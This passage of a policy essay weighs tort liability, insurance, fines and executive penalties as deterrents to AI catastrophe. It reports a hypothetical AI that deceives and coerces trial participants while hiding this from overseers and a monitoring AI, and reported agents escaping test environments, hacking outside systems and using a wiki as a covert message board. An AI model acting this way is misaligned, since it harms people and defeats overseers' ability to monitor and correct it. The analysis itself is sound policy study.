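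Private lawsuits solve part of the problem without relying on concern for reputation. Emons makes the government's threat of a fine believable by assuming that it wants the revenue. Injured people have the same motive because they keep the damages, so they have a reason to sue whether or not it will improve anyone's future behaviour. This makes the threat of civil liability more believable than the threat of a prosecution that an official can drop, as long as the company can still pay.

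### Certainty against severity

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of punishment deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the punishment. Criminologists have found that people respond much more to the chance. Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian reformer who helped found deterrence theory, thought that a certain but moderate punishment made a stronger impression than a cruel one. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last.

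The chance of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, that a prosecutor brings charges, that a court convicts and that the judge imposes a sentence. Almost all the evidence concerns the first of these, so Nagin concludes only that the certainty of apprehension deters. He does not claim the same for laws that make prison automatic after arrest.

He bases his view of severity on five studies that he considers convincing:

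- Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful reason to pay.
- Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Arrest rates were about 20% lower than in a similar group with one such conviction, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
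- Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia.
- Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending at the age of 18 in Florida, when young people come under the harsher adult courts, and found almost none.
- Hjalmarsson found that young men noticed the change, putting their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher on average, but found no convincing sign that they offended less.

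Nagin interprets these results as diminishing returns, in which the first weeks of punishment deter but adding years to an already long sentence deters little or not at all. The jail threat in the fines trial shows that certainty alone is not enough, because the penalty must also be unpleasant, though it need not be extreme.

Evidence on policing supports the same conclusion. When German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robberies rose sharply, though fraud was less affected. In an experiment by Sherman and Weisburd, roughly doubling patrols at places with many crimes cut calls about crime there by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence prevents offences, and much less by catching people afterwards. He also suggests that being caught matters so much because friends, relatives and employers may react to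 the arrest itself, whatever sentence follows.

Becker explained the greater effect of certainty by suggesting that offenders like taking risks. Someone who enjoys a gamble is deterred less by a small chance of a severe punishment than by a good chance of a mild one. That may fit some car thieves better than a company's board. A board with lawyers and risk models may come closer to Becker's calculation than a teenager does, so Nagin's findings do not automatically apply to a release decision.

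Research on companies gives only modest help in identifying when a later penalty changes a decision. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime, comparing laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent effect. None of this evidence comes from catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to measure how punishing them affects later decisions.

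A penalty for catastrophe is also uncertain because the catastrophe may never happen. In the worked example it has a 1% chance of happening, so even a perfect court leaves the firm a 99% chance of never facing a penalty. A penalty for skipping the precaution avoids this problem, because an inspector can check before anything goes wrong whether the firm did the testing. The firm saves $10 billion by skipping the precaution and adds $4 billion to its expected liability, so a fine of just over $6 billion would change its decision if it were sure to be caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $12 billion, which a firm worth $800 billion can pay. But the regulator then has to know which precautions are worth $10 billion. Shavell gives this as the main limit of safety regulation, and adds that a company that obeys the rules still does not bear the harm that remains.

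## Making companies pay: liability for AI catastrophes

A regulator that fines companies for skipping precautions has to know which precautions are worth taking. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, doubts that any government knows this for frontier models and thinks the companies know it only in part. He would make the companies pay for the risks they create and leave them to work out how to reduce those risks. He would do this through tort law, the branch of civil law that lets people sue whoever harmed them, even without a contract.

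### What a victim has to prove

The ordinary rule in tort law is negligence, under which the victim must identify something the company should have done and did not. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview by Filan, explains that this is hard with AI because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe, so a victim will struggle to name a precaution the company should have taken.

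Courts also ask a narrow question in negligence cases. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have built or released a certain kind of model at all, which is the question that matters most when the release is irreversible.

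Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove a lack of care. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon ones that can do great harm even when done carefully. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He thinks that training and deploying models with unpredictable abilities fits the definition, and that courts could recognise this without departing far from existing law, though he does not expect them to do so unprompted.

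Product liability is strict in name, but a victim who alleges a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The victim therefore still faces the difficulty of identifying the missing precaution. Product liability also applies only to commercial sellers, so it may not cover a model that escapes while its developer is using it internally.

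Strict liability gives a company reason to consider whether to release a model at all, as well as how carefully to do so. It does not solve the problem of a judgment-proof company, which cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. In the worked example, a company worth $800 billion expected to bear only $8 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm, leaving the other $92 billion to everyone else.

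Weil wants to close that gap with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. US courts generally reserve them for malice or recklessness, such as knowingly doing something dangerous. Weil argues that when ordinary damages are too small to deter, the court should add whatever is missing, even if the defendant meant no harm. Shavell, the economist behind the judgment-proof analysis, and Mitchell Polinsky had already argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a defendant escapes being sued.

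### Charging the catastrophe to the near miss

Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or closes the courts. But a model that could cause a catastrophe may well cause a smaller harm first, and the company can pay for that. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes increasing the damages for the smaller harm to account for the catastrophe that could have happened.

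In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from the weaker AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. The company presumably did not expect this behavior, or it would not have used the system. Since it was wrong about that, it could not have been confident that the system would fail in such a limited way.

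In an example from Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant also receives $20 million in punitive damages.

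Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect compensation for.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that the company could compensate.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the one halves the other, EP is 1. If halving the injury cuts the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
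- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Because of the last ratio, more of the money goes to injuries that resemble the catastrophe. Suppose a model with an N of $2 billion causes two harms of $5 million each, one by breaking into a hospital's computers (EP of 1) and one by making billing errors (EP of 0.2). The average EP is 0.6. The hospital would receive about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the billing customers would share about $330 million. The company would therefore work much harder to prevent the hacking than the billing errors.

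Juries would have to estimate N as a reasonable person would have when the company trained or deployed the model, given what the company knew or should have known. By the time of the trial, the danger may be close to zero because the company will have withdrawn the model. Weil suggests that testers could list the ways the model might cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each one the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it. Adding these up gives a lower limit for N, since the testers will have missed some of the ways.

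Weil defines CT as the harm expected in advance, but the clinical trial example uses the harm that occurred. If the company had thought beforehand that a failure was only 50% likely, the expected harm would be $5 million and the punitive damages would double to $4 billion. When it made its decision, the company would then expect to pay the full $2 billion on average. Dividing by the actual $10 million means the company owes $2 billion only half the time, so it expects to pay $1 billion on average, which covers only half of its risk.

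The same division gives the charge for each near miss in the $800 billion example. If half of all such releases lead to a near miss, the firm has to pay $184 billion for each one to cover the missing $92 billion. The firm then expects to lose $100 billion if it releases the model and gain $20 billion, so it holds the model back. The $10 billion precaution that it used to skip would now reduce its expected liability by $50 billion.

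| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Award the firm could pay | Firm's total expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $184 billion | $184 billion | $100 billion |
| 25% | $368 billion | $368 billion | $100 billion |
| 11.5% | $800 billion | $800 billion | $100 billion |
| 5% | $1,840 billion | $800 billion | $48 billion |
| 1% | $9,200 billion | $800 billion | $16 billion |

Below 11.5%, the award exceeds what the firm owns, so the firm no longer pays for all of its risk. Deterrence weakens gradually. At 5%, the threat still prevents a release worth $20 billion but not one worth $60 billion, and at 1% it prevents neither. The incentive to take precautions disappears sooner, because once any near miss would take everything the firm owns, making a catastrophe less likely no longer reduces what the firm would pay.

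These are enormous sums for a limited injury. For comparison, US tobacco companies agreed in a 1998 settlement to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

### When near misses are rare or hidden

Filan raised the worry to Weil that a very capable system may either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between for anyone to sue over. Weil answered that systems can fail visibly for several reasons. For example, a system might care only about a narrow goal and not mind getting caught afterwards, or it might attempt something ambitious and lack the ability to finish. He added that liability can deter companies without many near misses, or in principle any, as long as they expect that one is likely. But he conceded that if companies and their insurers can be confident that no near miss will come, they may run far too much risk, and other policies will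 have to deal with it.

Later events give his view some support. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and got into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies. Near misses that involve hacking therefore do not look rare, but they are weaker evidence about other routes to catastrophe. If somebody used published model weights to help make a biological weapon, the first visible failure might be the catastrophe itself.

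A company might also train a model to avoid the small, embarrassing near misses that lead to lawsuits without making it any less likely to cause a catastrophe. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and replies that the formula should therefore give heavy weight to EP, so that damages are highest for the injuries most closely tied to the catastrophe.

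That helps only up to a point. A firm that cuts its near misses from 50% of releases to 25% does not lower its expected liability, because the damages for each one double. But cutting them to 5% lowers its expected liability from $100 billion to $48 billion without reducing the risk of catastrophe. EP determines how damages are divided among the victims who sue, and it has no effect if nobody sues.

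Companies would have an even stronger financial incentive to hide near misses than to prevent them. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face break-in within days, but it might have been less open if it had faced a $184 billion award. A duty to report incidents would not help much unless the penalty for silence were far larger than the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, which would take about 500 years to add up to that award. However, companies cannot always hide an incident, because the victim may detect the intrusion on its own, as Hugging Face did.

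### Judges, juries and insurers

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. Trout lists this first among four objections to the proposal and adds that such a change would affect all of tort law.

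Weil agrees that the obstacle is serious. He told Filan not to expect judges to adopt his scheme, noting that they had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who were far more prestigious than he was. He puts more hope in legislation. A state legislature can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and a statute that sets out in advance what developers may have to pay would address the fair notice part of the due process concern. It would also be a better deterrent, since deterrence depends on what companies expect to pay before any case reaches a court.

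Trout also objects that injuries correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find, that juries will estimate the correlation erratically, and that the resulting signal will be so noisy that companies may prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Weil replies to the second objection that juries need not be accurate. If their errors are not biased in one direction, a company will still expect to pay roughly the right amount for its risk. He adds that anyone who regulates AI has to estimate the same risk, usually earlier, before a system's failure has provided any evidence. This seems right, but erratic juries are more of a problem when a single award can take a quarter of a company's value, because no company will face enough of these cases for the errors to average out.

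A company's leaders may also think the danger is tiny and ignore the threat. Weil would therefore require companies to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, which would give a more cautious party, the insurer, a say in the decision. He was due to present this proposal, along with strict liability and punitive damages, in a February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026). He says current policies top out at around $10 billion, a thousandth of the harm in the $800 billion example. Legislatures would also have to decide whether the insurance can cover punitive damages, since California and New York do not allow insurers to pay them.

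### Making rivals or the state pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if one frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, all the others should have to cover the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, judged by factors such as its computing power and its revenue from AI. State funds that pay the policyholders of failed insurers work on a similar principle.

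Suppose the firm's rivals are worth $4 trillion between them. Victims of the $10 trillion catastrophe could then recover $4.8 trillion instead of $800 billion. The firm still expects to lose only $8 billion from releasing the model, so its incentive to release it has not changed. But its rivals now expect to lose $40 billion from a release that earns them nothing, which gives them a strong reason to stop it. They could even pay the firm to wait, since its net gain from the release is only $12 billion.

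The scheme then depends on whether rivals can monitor each other's laboratories and act on what they find. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and proposes an antitrust exemption in the law to let them. Because companies might take more risks when others share the bill, he would require the responsible company to use up its own money first. He admits that the scheme does little if courts rarely find anyone liable.

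Governments also might not go through with it. Trout doubts that a state would let a critical developer fail, and there is more reason to doubt that it would bankrupt every developer at once.

Under Trout's own plan, the government would insure against AI catastrophes and require every developer above a certain level of computing power to pay a fee for each training run, before any harm occurs. Officials would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey.

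Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would leave a company's own answer out when setting its fee. He would also pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest.

In the worked example the fee would be roughly $92 billion, whether or not near misses were common. The firm would decline to train the model or find a safer way to train it. But this result depends on the accuracy of the survey. If the experts put the risk at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the fee would fall to about $10 billion, and a release worth $20 billion would look profitable again.

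Weil argues against taxing AI risk because anyone who could measure the risk well enough in advance to tax it could simply decide whether to allow the model. Trout can fairly reply that a rough fee paid in advance is better than exact damages that no court will collect. The state's promise to pay victims is worth less than the fee because, as Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof when the harm is existential.

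The United States already has a version of state insurance for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of plant operators and made them buy insurance up to the cap. Trout criticises the fees that operators paid for the government's cover, which were based on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could lower them only by building a smaller plant. Weil rejects the model for AI. He argues that a cap may make sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but that it removes the threat of liability for the disasters that developers most need to fear.

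### The bills of 2026

Legislators have been arguing over how badly a developer has to behave before anyone can sue it, a simpler matter than near misses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as the stick and immunity in return for openness as the carrot.

Illinois's SB 3444 would have given frontier developers an incentive to publish safety plans. Those that did would have been shielded from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The shield extended to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons made with a model's help. In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still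 getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another bill, SB 3261, based on published safety plans and incident reports.

The $800 billion firm would have lost what little incentive it had to take precautions, because its expected liability for a catastrophe caused by mere carelessness would have dropped from $8 billion to nothing. Oddly, the thresholds would also have let a developer escape ordinary lawsuits if its model killed 100 people, but not if it killed 99. Weil told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Other experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and in July Illinois enacted a different frontier law, SB 315.

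The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, took the opposite approach in a model bill, the ARCH Act. Under the bill, as summarized in the institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), a frontier developer would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that its model caused, and victims would not have to prove a defect. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

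That last rule would ease the problem of tracing harm back through strangers, which makes it hard to sue over published weights. But the copies will still be circulating in the sixth year, and strict liability does not give a company more money to pay with. A model bill has no legal force until a legislature passes it.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to class AI systems as products, so that people could sue over them as they would over a defective toy car (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). By 1 October 2026, after the hacking incidents, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a narrower bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

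The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Both could face criminal and civil penalties.

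The test for developers is close to negligence, which makes it hard to prove a case because someone must show what reasonable safeguards would have been. According to Roll Call, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, had urged strict liability at Hawley's hearing and warned that hacking laws written for human offenders can fail because they require proof of intent. The bill's narrow scope may still be useful, because hacking is the kind of near miss that has been happening. A law that reliably brought such incidents to court would supply the cases Weil's method needs, even though the bill itself does not make developers pay for the catastrophe that was avoided.

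Representative Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a broader plan for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

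Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. In the meantime, victims can use existing law. Ohm pointed to state tort law and to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also named suits under existing law as a main near-term route to redress.

### Fines beside revenue

Regulators can impose a fine without waiting for a victim to sue, but the maximum fines in US law are small compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day would total about $90 million over a quarter, roughly 0.5% of that revenue. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took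 in about every eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $20 million per violation according to Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, but Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports the figure as $20 million per day, which would be a far heavier penalty.

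The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, more than five times the most it could owe under the FRONTIER Act in the same year.

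It is still small compared with what a company might save by skipping precautions. In the worked example, the firm would take its $10 billion precaution only if the fine for skipping it exceeded $6 billion, even if inspectors were certain to catch the violation. The EU's maximum fine is about a third of that, and the FRONTIER Act's daily fine would take more than 16 years to add up to $6 billion. The European Commission's power to order a model off the market probably worries developers more than the fines do.

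The Commission may soon use its powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

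The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could fine a company over a model it sells but not over one that escapes during testing. The timing may also help the companies, since the Hugging Face break-in happened in July and the Commission's power to fine these providers began only on 2 August.

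## Personal liability for executives

Even the European Union's maximum fine comes out of the shareholders' money. If the Commission fined a developer $2 billion, an executive who owned 0.01% of the shares would lose about $200,000, and her bonus for an early release might easily cover that. A penalty on the executive herself is harder to pass on. A court can send her to prison, a regulator can bar her from the industry, and sometimes the law can make her give back what she earned. She can also go to prison after the company has gone bankrupt, so the law may still deter people at a company that could not pay a court judgment.

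Giorgos Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI and previously co-founded Nutrafol, a hair supplement company. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he argues that AI leaders can make billions from their decisions while risking nothing personally if their mistakes endanger everyone else. He overstates this a little, because executives' shares would lose most of their value after a disaster and ordinary criminal law still applies to them. But he is right that a company can treat a fine as "just another line item".

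### What a prosecutor has to prove

The strictest US rule on executive liability covers food and medicine. Shipping adulterated or mislabelled products is a crime, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent for a first offence. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small company that repackaged other firms' drugs, although the jury had not convicted the company. The Court held that the offence covers anyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment, even if they did not know anything was wrong.

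The Court went further in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said that he had delegated sanitation to others. The Court ruled that the prosecutor only had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An executive can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation. This rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, covers dietary supplements like the ones Tsetis sold.

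Penalties under the doctrine are light. Park paid a $250 fine, and the maximum for a first offence is a year in prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak. Under an AI version, the executive in charge of releases would be guilty if a release broke a safety law, whether or not she had read the test results. But the doctrine only determines who is responsible for an offence, and none of the US frontier laws makes it an offence to release a dangerous model.

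Signed certification ties an executive to a particular statement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's financial reports. An executive who signs a report knowing that it breaks the rules can face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if she does it wilfully. Having signed, she can't say that the accounts were somebody else's job, but the prosecutor still has to prove what she knew, which can be very hard. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him.

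An AI company's chief executive could similarly certify that a model had passed the tests in the company's safety plan. Early versions of California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's sponsor removed that requirement in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. To penalise her, a regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule in one of those areas and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably take to prevent it. The original law required the manager to prove she had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped this in May 2016, soon after the regime began.

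One case under these rules closely resembles an AI release. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many could not get into their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the bank's supplier was ready. An AI executive who accepted a contractor's assurance that a test environment was secure might face the same charge.

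Britain also has a crime of making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The prosecutor must prove that the manager knew of the risk, that her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of her, and that the decision caused the failure. In a similar case against an executive whose company published a dangerous model, causation would probably be the hardest to prove, since other people may have retrained the model before anyone misused it.

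Clawback rules make executives repay bonuses. Under US stock exchange rules in force since 2023, a listed company that has to correct its accounts must recover any bonus that the mistake inflated, going back three years, even if the executive did nothing wrong. An AI company could hold back some of an executive's shares for ten years and cancel them if a model escaped, which would give her a financial stake in the outcome even after she retired.

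| Form | What the authorities must prove | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer | The executive had the power to prevent or correct a violation and did not | 1 year for a first offence |
| Signed certification | The report broke the rules and the executive knew it | 20 years if wilful |
| Senior Managers Regime | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area and she did not take reasonable steps | None (fines and bans) |
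| Reckless decision causing a bank to fail | The manager knew of the risk, acted far below the expected standard and caused the failure | 7 years |
| Clawback | The company had to correct its accounts | None (repayment) |

The penalties are heaviest where the prosecutor has to prove the most about the executive's state of mind. This fits Hart's view that the law should punish people only when they are at fault, but it also means the penalties that are easiest to impose are the mildest.

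### Evidence from bankers and companies

The best evidence that personal liability makes managers more careful comes from nineteenth-century bankers. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the older law, much of a wife's property went to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that protected wives' property, so bankers who married after the change had less household wealth at stake than those who married before it.

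These laws came close to an experiment because they had nothing to do with banking. Banks whose managers married after a law came in borrowed more heavily relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married before and after the laws may have differed in other ways, such as age, but the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen the most, which suggests that reduced liability was the cause.

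An AI executive's position is different. The bankers risked ordinary business losses, and most would have expected a downturn during their careers. Their liability was automatic, so creditors did not have to prove recklessness to a jury. It also threatened their families' money, whereas an executive worth several billion dollars could lose most of her fortune and still live in luxury.

Research on corporate crime offers only weak evidence of deterrence. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, identified 265 eligible studies and calculated 25 average effects of laws, punishments and regulation. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was large. In the largest group of studies on punishment and offending by individuals, the average correlation was 0.029, which explains less than 0.1% of the variation in offending.

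Combinations of measures did better, with significant correlations of 0.096 for individuals and 0.114 for companies. Schell-Busey and the same team also favoured combinations in their 2016 review. The effects are still small, and in the 2014 review less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence.

These results do not show that prison would fail to deter AI executives. The punishment category covers many kinds of penalty, and Simpson and colleagues note that companies generally face a low risk of detection and fines often smaller than the harm. So the studies mostly measure the effects of weak and unlikely penalties. The bankers knew every day that their own money was at stake, and their behaviour fits Nagin's finding that certainty deters more than severity.

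The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a recent system aimed at individuals, is better evidence that banks now know who is responsible for what than that they take fewer risks. It relied largely on surveys and interviews, and a large majority of participating firms said the regime had improved behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and all the banks came under the regime at once, so there was no similar group of British banks for comparison.

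### Which event should trigger the penalty

How well a personal penalty works depends heavily on what triggers it. Suppose the founder of the same $800 billion company owns 1% of it and cares only about money. Releasing the model now earns her $200 million. The 1% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out her shares costs her $80 million on average, so she comes out $120 million ahead. If she also faces a 50% chance of prison after a catastrophe, her overall chance of prison is 0.5%. She will hold the model back only if she would pay more than $24 billion to avoid prison, three times what her shares are worth.

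Now suppose that the crime is skipping the $10 billion precaution, and that inspectors catch half of the executives who skip it. For the executive with 1% of the shares, skipping it saves $100 million and adds $40 million to her expected losses, a gain of $60 million. She will take the precaution if she would pay more than $120 million to stay out of prison, as most billionaires surely would. For a hired executive with 0.01% of the shares, the threshold is $1.2 million, compared with $240 million in the previous case.

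A prison term for causing a catastrophe therefore has to be 200 times as unpleasant as one for skipping the precaution.

### What the AI bills would punish

The criminal clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also applies before any harm occurs. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a breach, would face up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. An executive who told her engineers to keep running a suspended model would commit the crime even if she did not run it herself. The company would face a separate civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum.

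A prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which in US criminal law usually means that she knew her conduct was unlawful. That should be much easier than proving what she knew about a model's dangers, because the company would have received the order in writing. She also could not easily defend herself by arguing that the Secretary was wrong, because the bill would bar courts from re-examining a final order's validity in an enforcement case. The developer would have to challenge the order in a separate lawsuit.

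The clause does not cover the decision to release. Suppose an executive overrules her testers and publishes a model's weights on Monday, and the Secretary issues an order on Tuesday. She has broken no order, and the order cannot bring back the copies. The clause gives more protection against a model the company uses internally, because people can still switch it off.

Extending the clause to releases would require a standard for judging them. The bill contains one for outside assessors, who would check that a company has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Regulators can use a standard like that, but a jury would struggle to decide beyond reasonable doubt that a 1% chance of disaster was too high for a model that might also speed up medical research. It would be much easier to prove that an executive failed to run a required test or lied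 about its results.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would impose heavier penalties. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. A person who broke the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty". An executive who continued development during the pause could go to prison even if the model never harmed anyone. The 3 September 2026 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as forthcoming.

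Other proposals use criminal law against companies. The Office of Sen. Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) describes penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). A company cannot go to prison, so a criminal conviction mostly means a fine and a damaged reputation, which may have little effect on its executives.

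Tsetis comes closest to covering the decision to release a system. He would hold individuals responsible when they knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Hiding problems is already a familiar kind of offence and would be the easiest of these to prosecute. Underfunding would be much harder to prosecute, because nobody has established how much safety funding is adequate.

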